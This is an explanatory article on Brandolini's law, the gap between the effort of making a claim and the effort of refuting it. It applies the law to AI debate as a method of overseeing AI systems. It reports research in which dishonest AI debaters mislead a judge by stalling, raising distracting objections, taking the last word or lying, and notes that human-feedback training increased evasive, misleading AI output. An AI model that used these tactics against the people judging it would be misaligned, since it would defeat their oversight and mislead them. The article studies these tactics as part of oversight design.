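# The asymmetry in length between making a claim and correcting it

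## What the asymmetry says and which costs it compares

A false claim can be a single short sentence, while refuting it often takes a long paragraph or a whole article. Writers on religion and economics complained of this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and since 2013 it has been popularly known as Brandolini's law, or the bullshit asymmetry principle. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems argue, answer questions, summarise documents and explain their own answers under length limits. If a refutation needs more room than the falsehood it answers, a length limit could help whoever is wrong. But people who cite the law do not all have the same quantity in mind, which causes some of the disagreement about it.

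### Brandolini and his predecessors

Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, posted the adage on Twitter in January 2013. He wrote that refuting bullshit takes "an order of magnitude" more energy than producing it, or about ten times as much. He had been reading *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book on quick and deliberate judgement, and had then watched the journalist Marco Travaglio and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi argue on a political talk show.

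As *Machine Bullshit* (2025) recounts, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech produced with complete indifference to its truth. It is unclear whether Brandolini had Frankfurt in mind, but the definition explains one half of the asymmetry, because a speaker who does not care whether a statement is true can skip the work of finding out. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), a paper on how social media might answer misinformation, makes much the same argument about fake news, which is cheap to produce because its makers do without the resources that reporting needs.

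Brandolini didn't specify a unit for "energy" or measure it. Itamar, in *Brandolini's Law*, calls the adage a general observation rather than an empirical fact, and offers a weaker version without the tenfold figure, that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create. The University of Sydney's *bulldust assymetry factor in fake news* (2022) uses time instead of energy. Jeff Yates, who reports on disinformation for Radio-Canada, also used time to compare the work behind a pineapple importer's YouTube video about COVID-19 with the work of checking it. By his account, the video took 15 minutes to make and three days to fact-check, which is a factor of nearly a hundred if each day is eight hours.

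The French economist Frédéric Bastiat had made a similar complaint, but about length, in *Economic Sophisms* in 1845. His opponents, the defenders of tariffs, "need only a few words to set forth a half-truth", he wrote, while showing that it is a half-truth takes "long and arid dissertations". The reason he gave is that a tariff does its good at a single point, where anyone can see it, and spreads its harm thinly over a wide area. One of his examples is the remark that a machine has put thirty workmen out on the street. Bastiat can't simply deny the remark, because it may be true. He disputes the conclusion that machinery is an evil, and to refute it he has to trace the machine's effects, then the effects of those effects, and hope the reader stays patient.

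Sixty years before that, the English clergyman George Horne had put figures on the problem in *Letters on Infidelity*, a reply to sceptics about the Bible. "Pertness and ignorance may ask a question in three lines", he wrote, and learning would need thirty pages to answer it. At thirty lines to the page, that is a ratio of 300 to one, though it should not be read as a measurement. Horne, defending scripture in 1784, and Bastiat, defending free trade in 1845, both assumed that the long answers were the true ones. People who are mistaken can make the same complaint about short objections, so the need for a long reply does not by itself show that the reply is right.

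### Counting the words

Length is at least something one can count. The University of Sydney gives the story of Nero's fiddle as an early case of fake news, and it makes a convenient specimen. The claim, "Nero fiddled while Rome burned", is five words long. The shortest denial, "He did not", is three, so at this level the truth is the briefer of the two. A denial with its reason, "He did not: Rome had no fiddles", takes seven. A correction that brings its evidence along might read as follows:

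> Nero may have sung while Rome burned, but he did not fiddle, because the fire was in AD 64 and bowed instruments reached Europe centuries later. The historian Tacitus, a child at the time, says that Nero was at Antium, on the coast, when the fire broke out, and that he came back and opened his gardens to the homeless. Tacitus also mentions a rumour that Nero sang of the fall of Troy during the fire. Suetonius and Cassius Dio, both born after the fire, state as fact that he sang.

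That comes to 94 words, nearly nineteen times the length of the claim.

So the ratio for the same falsehood ranges from 0.6 to almost 19, depending on which reply the reader accepts as a refutation. Three words are enough for a reader who trusts the speaker, and seven are enough for one who knows roughly when fiddles appeared. But the seven-word reply rules out only the fiddle. A reader who took the story to mean that Nero amused himself while the city burned may fairly answer that he could have played something else. Most of the 94-word reply addresses that broader charge, and it does not quite clear him.

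Word counts from real disputes are rare, but *Disinformation From Within and Brandolini's Law* (Husser, 2025) provides one. Casey Husser, a physician, set out to rebut a 2,300-word article in which Vinay Prasad, a professor of epidemiology, had defended several of Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s health proposals. Husser needed over 9,000 words to address what he estimated was 80 per cent of the article's disinformation. That is about four times the length of the original, and it would have been about five times if he had addressed the rest at the same rate. Husser notes that this is less than an order of magnitude.

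This is one author's count on a contested subject, and Husser alone decided what needed rebutting. He also could have been briefer, since he included a list of foreign laws, among them Ireland's on wearing camouflage. The variation within the article is more informative than the total. Prasad had given Pfizer's entire revenue for 2022, $100 billion, as its profit from vaccines, and Husser corrected that in two short sentences, but he spent about fifteen paragraphs on raw milk. Part of the reason is that Prasad's main statistic on milk, seven infections a year for every 100,000 people who drink it raw, was correct by Husser's own account. Husser objected to the missing comparison with pasteurised milk and to the conclusion that Prasad drew. This is another example of Bastiat's half-truth, and half-truths seem to add more to the length of a rebuttal than plain errors do.

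Any such figure also reflects a selection effect, because people don't write 9,000 words against a claim that no one believed. The falsehoods that attract a full rebuttal have already caught on, perhaps because they flatter a prejudice or because an expert has endorsed them, and they are probably harder to refute than falsehoods in general. By contrast, mathematicians regularly dismiss long "proofs" of famous problems in a few minutes, and in those cases the false proof makes up nearly all of the writing.

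### Searching, writing and reading

Word counts leave out most of Yates's three days of work, which included calling and interviewing experts and transcribing the interviews before he had a text to publish. It helps to distinguish three costs. *Writing length* is the number of words in a claim or correction. *Search cost* is the effort needed to find out where a claim or argument is wrong. *Reading cost* is the amount of text a reader or judge must read before deciding. Brandolini's "energy" could mean any of these or their sum. Bastiat's dissertations involve writing length and, for their readers, reading cost.

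Testing a claim can take far longer than stating it or reporting the result. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli". The diet takes five words to propose, but testing it on a general population would take years, and the result might fit in one line.

Arithmetic offers a cleaner case, in which the correction is short but hard to find. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking them takes a split second. Suppose somebody claims that the product has no factor 1,000 digits long. Either prime refutes the claim, fits on one page, and can be checked by a computer with one division. But a person who does not already know the primes cannot write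 that correction, however much space they are given. Bastiat, by contrast, knew at once what the protectionist had left out, but needed many words to explain it.

The length of a correction can also differ from the amount of reading it requires. Husser took Prasad's assertions in their original order so that readers could match each one to its rebuttal, and someone who cares only about fluoride can read a few hundred of the 9,000 words. A mathematician can object in five words, "line 412 does not follow", but a judge who wants to be sure may have to read the 411 lines before it.

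Sometimes a person can do the searching in advance. Wei observes that anyone with an answer key can check the answer to a competition problem at a glance. Bastiat hoped his book would likewise give legislators a ready-made analysis when they had no time to do their own, but Horne expected the same question to return the next year as if nobody had ever written on the subject. *Rescuing Counterspeech* notes that a correction does nothing for a person who believed the falsehood and never sees the reply. That is a problem of distribution, which changing the correction's length will not solve.

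### Language models, rewards and judges

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Developers usually set length limits in tokens. English text tends to have somewhat more tokens than words, so the 94 words on Nero would be perhaps 125 tokens.

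Some of what a large language model (LLM) writes is easy to check. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) mentions computer code, which one can run, and web addresses that the model may have made up, which one can click. Other output is hard to check, and this affects how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries an answer and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from an automatic test, human raters or a second model. Wei argues that the easier a task's results are to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it, and cites Brandolini's law for tasks that are hard to verify, such as essay writing, where fact-checking every statement may take longer than writing the essay.

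A rater who cannot check every statement may well reward what merely sounds right. *Machine Bullshit* reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback increased every tested form of bullshit, including empty rhetoric and weasel words. Developers can also account for length in training with a length penalty, which reduces the reward as the output grows. A length limit instead caps how much the model or speaker may write.

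AI debate is one proposal for cases in which checking a claim is too much work for the person who has to decide. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do and may be a human or another model. The honest debater defends the true answer and its opponent defends the false one. The judge's verdict can serve as the reward in training. The appeal is that the honest debater looks for the flaw in the opposing argument, so the judge only has to read the debate.

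### Three views of a limit on text

Bastiat's complaint suggests that length limits favour falsehood. A false claim fits within almost any limit, but its correction often does not, so a tighter limit gives a larger advantage to the side that is wrong.

Supporters of AI debate can answer that a well-designed debate makes refutation short. An argument for a false conclusion rests on smaller claims, and if the conclusion follows from them, at least one must be false. The honest debater only has to point to a false one. Some supporters make the stronger claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

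Research on human readers suggests that short corrections often suffice and that long texts can mislead in their own ways. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* cites two studies in which refutations of at most 140 characters countered false tweets better than simple retractions did.

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can find the flaw. Those who hope debate will work assume that the honest debater can, but Cook's primes show that a refutation may be short and easy to check yet too hard to find. A lot also depends on how much the judge must read. The length of the transcript (everything the debaters write) hardly matters if one sub-claim settles the dispute, but if that sub-claim makes sense only in context, the judge must still read 411 lines.

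A length limit means leaving something out. If the correction about Nero stops after 53 words, it ends with the emperor opening his gardens to the homeless. The remaining sentences are as accurate as before, but they omit the rumour that he sang, so the reader is left with a half-truth in Nero's favour.

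## The case that a length limit favours the false side

The correction about Nero is long partly for a logical reason. If a reader accepts that Rome had no fiddles but replies that Nero could have played something else, the reader is now claiming that he played some instrument while the city burned. To rule that out directly, a historian would have to account for every instrument on every night of the fire. To refute the claim that Nero never did anything for the homeless, a historian would only have to show that he opened his gardens to them for one evening.

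### Logical form and the burden of proof

One counterexample refutes a claim that all things of some kind are a certain way, but proving the claim may require checking every case. If the claim is only that at least one of them is that way, a single example proves it, but a refutation may have to rule out every case. Sometimes a general reason rules them all out at once. For example, the four-word sentence "Rome had no fiddles" rules out any fiddle Nero might have owned.

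A length limit hurts the truth when the truth is a general statement and the falsehood is an alleged exception to it. Suppose a farmer has a thousand sheep. If all are healthy and a neighbour says that one is sick, the farmer may have to show all thousand to refute the claim. If one is sick and the farmer says that all are healthy, the neighbour can refute this by pointing at the sick one. The denial of an "all are" claim is always a "there is one" claim, so one side of the dispute needs more space than the other. Either side can be true, so logical form does not in itself favour falsehood. Many rumours do allege an exception, such as that one of the batches was contaminated or that somebody on the committee took money.

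The logicians Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz turned such disputes into a game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) describes. A player who makes a claim about every case must defend whichever case the challenger picks. A player who claims that there is at least one case of something gets to pick it, but must supply it when challenged. "And" works like "all", since the challenger chooses which half to attack, and "or" works like "there is one". A single play is short either way, because even if the farmer makes a claim about a thousand sheep, he only has to answer for one. A proof can be much longer, because it requires a strategy that wins whatever the challenger picks, and writing that out may mean covering every sheep.

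In the game, the neighbour who says that one sheep is sick has to point it out, but in real arguments people dispute who has the burden of proof. Lawyers use the term *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof, for a demand that nobody could meet, such as proving that something never happened. One remedy is to reverse the burden. Competitive debaters also try to make their opponents prove more than they need to. According to WUDC (2023), the judging manual of the World Universities Debating Championship, a team cannot create a burden just by asserting it. For example, a team that proposes to vaccinate law-abiding citizens first in major epidemics need not show that these citizens should come first at other times, or that nobody else should get the vaccine.

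The burden of proof matters more under a length limit. If time runs out before either side has settled the question, the judge still has to decide, and the side with the burden loses.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of AI debate in which one can calculate what a length limit does. They call it feature debate. A world is an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Both debaters see the whole list. The judge sees none of it, but knows the prior, meaning how probable each possible world was at the start. The question is a function of the features, and its true answer is also a number from 0 to 1, where 1 can stand for "yes". The debate then runs as follows:

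1. The debaters choose their answers at the same time.
2. A random draw decides who speaks first, and they take turns. Each argument reveals the true value of one feature that nobody has revealed yet.
3. After *N* rounds, with one argument from each debater per round, the judge works out the expected answer given the features revealed so far. That is the judge's final belief.
4. Each debater's score is the distance between the opponent's answer and the judge's belief, minus the distance between the debater's own answer and that belief.

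*N* stands for the judge's patience. A debater scores best by giving the answer the judge will end up believing, whether or not it is true. Kovařík and Carey therefore measure a debate by its error, which is how far skilled debaters' chosen answers would be from the truth. They call a debate truth-promoting if its error is always zero.

Proposition 9 shows that a debate of *N* rounds is truth-promoting for any question that depends on at most *N* features. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, whatever the opponent does, so neither can gain by answering falsely. Proposition 10 shows that if the question depends on *N* + 1 features, the error of an *N*-round debate can be 1, the maximum, in the worst world, and for some questions it averages 1/2 over all worlds.

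One of their hard questions is whether every feature in some set equals 1. Suppose the set has ten features, all equal to 1, and the judge thinks each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The honest debater answers 1 (yes) and the dishonest debater answers 0 (no). Before anyone speaks, the judge gives the true answer a probability of 1/1,024, which is 1/2 multiplied by itself ten times. Each relevant feature that the honest debater reveals doubles that probability.

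| Relevant features revealed | Judge's belief that all ten are 1 | Honest debater's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/1,024 | −0.998 |
| 5 | 1/32 | −0.94 |
| 8 | 1/4 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | +1 |

Half of the proof brings the judge to about 3 per cent, nine tenths of it earns a draw, and only the tenth feature settles the question. The dishonest debater just has to avoid helping, and can spend every turn on features 11, 12 and 13, which are irrelevant to the question. Everything both debaters say is true. In a five-round debate the best answer for either of them to give is 1/32, so a system trained on this score would learn to answer 1/32 when the right answer is 1.

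If each feature is either 0 or 1, one missing feature leaves the judge undecided. Kovařík and Carey get the maximal error of 1 by letting each feature take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that an unseen feature is exactly 1 is then zero, so the judge completely rejects the truth until the last feature is revealed.

If one of the ten features is 0 instead, the claim "all are 1" is false, and the honest debater can refute it in one move by revealing the 0. The dishonest debater could reveal the other nine, all equal to 1, without changing the result. Because one round is enough, a stricter length limit doesn't put the honest debater at a disadvantage.

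Under this prior, the ten features can be filled in 1,024 equally likely ways, and a five-round debate goes wrong in only one of them. The average error is about 0.001. The worst case is bad because it is a world the judge had almost ruled out. If the judge had started out 99 per cent sure that each feature was 1, as an inspector might be about the parts of a new aircraft, belief in the truth would start at 90 per cent and reach 95 per cent after five features. In both versions the length limit favours whatever the judge already believed, so it helps a falsehood only if the judge was inclined to accept it. The judge may well be inclined to accept the falsehoods that attract long rebuttals.

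Asking whether the number of 1s among the ten features is odd does produce the average error of 1/2. Each feature is equally likely to flip the answer or leave it unchanged, so a judge who has seen nine features knows no more about the answer than one who has seen none. Unless a single debater has enough turns to reveal all ten, the best-scoring answer is 1/2 in every world. The length limit hurts the true answer without helping the opposite one, because both debaters do best by answering 1/2.

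### Distractions and the last word

In the ten-feature example, the dishonest debater wins by saying nothing useful. Kovařík and Carey also describe a more active tactic they call distracting evidence, in which the debater makes a misleading point that sounds serious and takes several replies to explain away.

Suppose two debaters are arguing over whether a bridge is safe, and it is. The dishonest debater reveals that its steel came from a batch that the maker recalled. The steel then passed four separate tests that together answer this objection, but the honest debater needs one turn to report each test. Kovařík and Carey model this kind of case by multiplying the original question by an extra factor, which is 0 if the problem is present and any part of the fix is missing, and 1 otherwise. They make the problem very improbable beforehand, so the factor doesn't change the judge's starting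 belief. Once the problem is revealed, the judge's belief in the truth drops to zero, because the judge considers the complete fix just as improbable. That belief recovers only when the honest debater has revealed every part of the fix.

If the debate has ten rounds and each objection needs four replies, answering two objections takes eight of the honest debater's ten turns and leaves two for the case itself. A third objection raises the number of replies needed to twelve, so the judge's belief ends at zero however strong the original case was. The dishonest debater has used three turns. If each objection needs ten replies, which is Brandolini's figure, a single objection takes all ten of the honest debater's turns. The objections are again true statements that leave something out, like Bastiat's thirty workmen.

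A dishonest debater who speaks last can exploit the length limit with an objection that takes only one step to answer. The honest debater has no turn left to reply, so they would have had to use earlier turns to answer the objection before anyone raised it.

Kovařík and Carey show the value of the last word most clearly with the odd-or-even question, when the judge expects nearly every feature to be 0. Suppose the judge gives each of the ten features a 1 per cent chance of being 1, but all of them are in fact 1. At the start, the judge puts the probability that the number of 1s is odd at 9 per cent. Revealing one feature raises this to 92 per cent, revealing a second lowers it to 7, and revealing a third raises it to 93, so the judge confidently changes sides each time. With one round of debate, the judge's final probability of "odd" is 92 per cent if the debater arguing for it speaks last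 and 9 per cent if the opponent does.

They draw a practical test from this. If rerunning the debate with the speaking order reversed changes the debaters' scores a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. They prove that the error is at least half the gap between the judge's two possible final beliefs. In the one-round example, the gap is about 83 percentage points, so the error is at least 41 points.

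Passing the test proves much less. In the five-round debate about whether all ten features are 1, the judge ends at 1/32, an error of 31/32, whichever side goes first, so the debate passes. The test would detect a last-minute objection but not steady stalling. Tournament organisers deal with the last word by rule instead. WUDC rules bar the closing speakers on both sides from adding new arguments, although, according to the manual, the final speaker could often be very persuasive by doing so.

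Kovařík and Carey also analyse a type of debate in which each argument is an independent piece of evidence and speaking order makes no difference. The arguments' effects on the odds multiply, and each debater uses the strongest ones first. A length limit can still mislead the judge. For example, the true answer might have twenty small pieces of evidence, each of which doubles the odds in its favour, while the false answer has three large pieces, each of which multiplies the odds in its favour by eight. If the judge starts out undecided, the odds after three rounds are 64 to 1 for the false answer. They are even after nine rounds, and after twenty they are 2,048 to 1 for the true answer.

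This argument is close to Bastiat's account of tariffs. It is probably the best general reason to expect length limits to hurt some true claims, because it doesn't depend on tricks or a confused judge. But a length limit favours the true side when that side's case is the one made up of a few large points.

Short debates can also come close to the truth if the importance of successive features falls quickly. Kovařík and Carey consider a version in which each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. If the answer varies by no more than 1 across all worlds, the error is at most 1/8 after nine rounds and 1/32 after 25.

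### The Gish gallop and the dropped argument

Public debaters encountered the stalling problem long before anyone modelled it. In *Debates and the Globetrotters*, Scott (1994) advised scientists to avoid formal debates with creationists. She objected to a tactic she named the "Gish Gallop", after Duane Gish of the Institute for Creation Research. A debater using it talks for 45 minutes or an hour and makes far more claims than anyone could answer in the same format.

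The anthropologist Eugenie Scott gives the example of a creationist who mentions that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould has said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The claim takes one sentence, but a scientist who replies has to explain that Gould was talking about the rate of evolution, not whether it occurred, and that a famous scientist's word is not proof. Even if the scientist answers several such points well, the audience is left with what Scott calls the "Yeah, but..." syndrome. They think that perhaps the creationist was wrong about radiometric dating, but wonder why nobody answered the question about polonium halos.

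A speaker who makes a claim every half minute makes 90 in 45 minutes. If each answer takes four times as long as the claim, which was roughly Husser's ratio, an opponent with equal time can answer 22 of them, leaving 68 unanswered.

Logical form is a poor guide to these ratios. "There are no transitional forms" is a claim about all fossils, so logically one intermediate fossil refutes it. Scott nevertheless lists it among the claims that leave the scientist with much more talking to do, because an audience with little science needs to learn what an intermediate form is before it can recognise one. Explaining a single counterexample may therefore take ten minutes.

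Scott was writing from experience and did not measure anything. She also describes audiences that arrived in church buses to cheer for the creationist, and more time would not have won many of them over. Her proposed remedy still matters here because it makes the speeches shorter. The creationist gets ten minutes on one agreed topic, the scientist gets five to rebut, and the creationist gets two more to reply. Then they swap roles. The person answering gets half as long as the person attacking but, in her view, at least has a fighting chance. She wanted to limit how many claims could pile up before a reply. She had no objection to radio and television, where she could interrupt Gish and ask whether one of his claims implied something false. By her account, the institute refused the short format whenever anyone offered it.

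The National Center for Science Education (NCSE, 2023), which Scott used to direct, reports a later definition of hers in which the galloper's information may be "accurate or not". That definition makes the gallop more like feature debate, where the dishonest debater never says anything untrue.

How well galloping works depends on how the judge treats unanswered claims, which American school debaters call dropped arguments. Under the *General Debate Judge Guide*, an undated handout for tournament judges, a dropped argument is "automatically considered true", even if the judge disagrees with it, and the other team cannot return to it later in the round. A debater who expects this rule can read a long list of arguments at high speed, see which ones the opponent misses, and build the final speech on those. Debaters call this fast reading "spreading", from "speed" and "reading".

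The guide offers some protection against unanswered arguments. A team that drops an argument loses only that argument, not the round. Having more arguments is not enough to win, since a team must show that the ones it is winning outweigh the others, and judges disregard anything missing from the final speeches. So a weak point that goes unanswered does limited damage unless it would decide the question if true. Kovařík and Carey's distractions are of that type, because each one brings the judge's belief to zero until somebody answers it.

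Other organisations have softer rules. NCFCA's *Team Policy Debate Judge Reminders and FAQs* (2025), written for an American Christian league, tells judges not to expect answers to every argument, because debaters have limited time and must choose. Under WUDC rules, an unanswered argument keeps the strength it had when the speaker made it, so a weak one stays weak. Teams may skip a point that is both seriously implausible and marginal, and they get no credit for the number of arguments alone. But judges may not refute arguments for them, and a team must still rebut an implausible argument if the other side's whole case rests on it.

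Making many objections can help the galloper even under the softer rule. Suppose ten objections remain unanswered, any one of them would be fatal if correct, and the judge gives each a 10 per cent chance of being correct. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is about 65 per cent. But a sensible judge would doubt that they are independent. If an opponent picks ten of a speaker's thirty claims and shows that all ten are wrong, the other twenty deserve less credit than before. Scott's audiences seem to have done the opposite, treating each unanswered claim as if it came from a reliable source.

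### Reading a debater's silence

Like those audiences, Kovařík and Carey's judge ignores the fact that a debater with something to gain chose what to reveal, although it updates correctly on each revealed feature. In the ten-feature example, the dishonest debater opens with feature 11. If any of the ten had been 0, revealing it would have won the debate immediately, so the choice of feature 11 is strong evidence that none of them is 0. A judge who considered this could stop after one round and get the answer right. The poor result for the truth therefore depends on the judge not making this inference, though the inference also requires a debater who knows all the features and plays well.

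In *Debates and Decisions*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked 58 students to imagine a dispute over which of two television channels is better, with an expert's report for each weekday. The opponent has quoted Tuesday's report. Wednesday's and Thursday's reports both support the student's side, but the student has time to quote only one. The two reports are equally good evidence, yet about 69 per cent of the students thought Wednesday's was the better reply. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that a listener would take skipping Wednesday as an admission that Wednesday's report favoured the opponent.

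They then worked out how well a listener can do by using such admissions. In their model, five aspects each favour one of two debaters, the listener wants to side with whoever has the majority, and the debate has room for only two arguments. If only one debater speaks, and wins by showing any two favourable aspects, the listener is wrong in ten of the 32 possible states. Under the best rule they found, one debater makes an argument and the other replies, but only certain replies to each argument count. For example, if the first debater cites aspect 1, the second wins only by citing aspect 2. This rule cuts the errors caused by the length limit from ten to three, two of which benefit the first speaker and one the second.

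The convention on dropped arguments relies on the same inference, since it treats silence as an admission. This is reasonable when the missing reply would have been short. A debater who could have won by revealing a single 0 but talked about something else very likely had no 0. In a Gish gallop, however, a debater may leave a claim unanswered because the reply would have taken ten minutes they did not have. A judge needs to know how long the missing reply would have been to tell these cases apart.

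Feature debate also leaves out lying, which real debaters do. Kovařík and Carey assume that an opponent could point out any false statement about a feature, and that the judge, who can check one feature per debate, would then catch and punish the liar. But the opponent needs a turn left to do this, so a lie in the last speech could go unpunished. They also assume that exposing a lie is easy, which the scientists in Scott's account would have disputed.

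The other omission probably makes the model too pessimistic. Its debaters can reveal single features but cannot make high-level claims, such as "all ten are 1" or "the steel passed every test". Kovařík and Carey think such claims are critical for debate to work. If an honest debater could say "all ten are 1" in the first turn, and the judge then required the opponent to name an exception, the honest debater would not need ten turns. Glazer and Rubinstein briefly mention a debate of this kind, in which the first debater lists three aspects as favourable and the second wins only by showing that one of them is not. This debate takes two moves and requires proof of at most one aspect. The listener is never wrong, provided the second debater knows which aspect to attack.

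## The case that debate makes refutation short

Kovařík and Carey were modelling an earlier proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in which the debaters can make high-level claims. *AI safety via debate* suggested training AI systems by having them argue before a human judge, eventually in ordinary language. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which is nearly the opposite of Brandolini's law. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting, but they give a reason to expect it: a debate can settle a large question while covering only a small part of the argument about it.

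### One path through the tree

In the game, two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, receive the same question and each state an answer. Neither is assigned a side, so both can give the same answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing. One debater's win is the other's loss. Each system practises against a copy of itself, as Go programs do, and learns whatever makes it more likely to win.

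Suppose Alice and Bob debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she resigns, and the judge goes to Bali after a debate of four statements.

A complete comparison would be far longer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a paper about the people who would judge such debates, sketches part of it, including jet lag, the cost of the flight and a business call at an awkward hour. Each point has replies and the replies have replies, so the argument forms a tree. If debaters had five options at every turn, a debate of ten statements could go nearly ten million ways, but any one debate follows only one of them.

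The judge can rely on that path instead of the whole tree because the debaters chose it. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so when the passport objection fails, the judge can infer that her others would have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where the best first move depends on every possible continuation. An amateur who watches one game between two professionals can still count the score and learn which is probably stronger. But the inference depends on the debaters' skill. If Alice is bad at predicting which objections will succeed, the judge can infer very little from her silence about jet lag.

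A debater who changes arguments loses. If Alice had answered Bob's suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule keeps the debate on one path, unlike a conversation in which two people learn from each other. Irving and colleagues think that long arguments are usually long only because they cover many branches. Bastiat had to cover every branch because he could not know which one a given reader would dispute, whereas in a debate the opponent has to reveal it.

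### One flaw is enough

Under the dropped-argument rule, a school debater has to answer every argument the opponent makes. Irving and colleagues want the judge to apply the reverse rule, so that a debater only has to expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many there are.

Under this rule, a scientist who has time to answer only 22 of the 90 claims in a Gish gallop can choose the worst one and spend the whole 45 minutes on it. Every extra claim also adds to the galloper's risk. If each claim independently has a 95 per cent chance of surviving scrutiny, there is an 86 per cent chance that three claims all survive, but only about a 1 per cent chance that 90 do. A careless but honest speaker runs the same risk, so the rule should lead both sides to say less.

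Under the rule, Husser could have won the dispute with Prasad by stopping after the two sentences on Pfizer's revenue, but readers would have learned nothing about raw milk. Irving and colleagues still want the judge to punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. The verdict is meant to train the debaters, and a system that loses whenever it makes such statements should learn to stop making them.

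A flaw in one claim refutes the conclusion only if the conclusion depends on that claim. If Bob gives ten separate reasons why a bridge is unsafe, each sufficient on its own, Alice can refute one and leave nine. She has shown that Bob is unreliable, and a judge may reasonably discount the other nine, but she has not shown that the bridge is safe. Irving and colleagues also say that human judges may find the rule unintuitive and would then need explicit instructions. If Bob makes one moving argument and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

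Cumulative evidence is even harder to fit to the rule. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that 50 out of 99 papers support a conclusion. If just one of the 50 doesn't support it, the claim loses its majority. With 66 supporting papers, the claim would keep its majority after sixteen such errors. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments difficult to judge, and that this version would need experiments.

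The rule helps against Kovařík and Carey's distracting evidence. Alice can say in one turn that the bridge's recalled steel passed all four tests, and Bob must name one it failed or concede the point. This saves three turns, provided the judge believes Alice until Bob names a test.

### Halving a disagreement

Some arguments seem impossible to shorten because each step depends on the one before. For these, Irving and colleagues have one debater state the result at the halfway point, and the opponent then picks which half to dispute. Their example is counting primes.

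Take the 1,024 numbers from 0 to 1,023, of which 172 are prime, and suppose Alice says that 173 are. The judge asks her for separate counts of the lower and upper halves, which have to add up to 173. The true counts add up to 172, so at least one of hers is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. The debate might go as follows:

| Halving | Alice's counts for the two halves | Range Bob picks | True count there |
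|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–511: 97; 512–1,023: 76 | 512–1,023 | 75 |
| 2 | 512–767: 38; 768–1,023: 38 | 768–1,023 | 37 |
| 3 | 768–895: 19; 896–1,023: 19 | 896–1,023 | 18 |
| 4 | 896–959: 8; 960–1,023: 11 | 960–1,023 | 10 |
| 5 | 960–991: 5; 992–1,023: 6 | 992–1,023 | 5 |
| 6 | 992–1,007: 2; 1,008–1,023: 4 | 992–1,007 | 1 |
| 7 | 992–999: 1; 1,000–1,007: 1 | 1,000–1,007 | 0 |
| 8 | 1,000–1,003: 1; 1,004–1,007: 0 | 1,000–1,003 | 0 |
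| 9 | 1,000–1,001: 0; 1,002–1,003: 1 | 1,002–1,003 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,002: 0; 1,003: 1 | 1,003 | 0 |

After ten halvings, Alice has committed to 1,003 being prime. It is 17 times 59, so Bob wins. The judge has done ten additions and checked one number. Alice could have put her extra prime somewhere else, but each split would still have left a false count in one of the halves. If she had given the correct total, 172, and kept to the true counts, Bob would have ended at a number she was right about whichever halves he picked.

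Doubling the range adds only one halving, so a dispute over about a million numbers takes 20 halvings. The same procedure works for a long simulation. Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, and Bob says which half contains the error. They repeat this until they disagree about a single step. The procedure fails if the simulation involves chance, because a dishonest debater can choose the random events. A hundred heads in a row is implausible, but each toss is plausible on its own, so a judge who looks at only one will see nothing wrong.

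Debaters can use a related shortcut for mathematical proofs. A judge who is told that line 412 does not follow may have to read the 411 lines before it. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the proof runs to thousands of pages, and Alice says that Lemma 23.8, on page 1,729, is the *first* mistake. By saying "first" she accepts everything before it, so the judge can take the earlier pages as agreed, and she can't move on to a different error if this one fails. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they continue until they reach a single inference. The judge may not know what a "free functor" is, but can still check whether a statement about free functors follows from three others that both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether people are really good at checking logic in words they do not understand.

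Computer scientists had worked out similar methods for disputes over long computations. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), one party lists several intermediate states of a computation and a challenger identifies the first wrong one. With ten states in each list, a dispute over a million-step computation takes about six rounds, after which the judges check one step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a halving method for checking the output of large AI systems, assuming that at least one of the two parties is honest.

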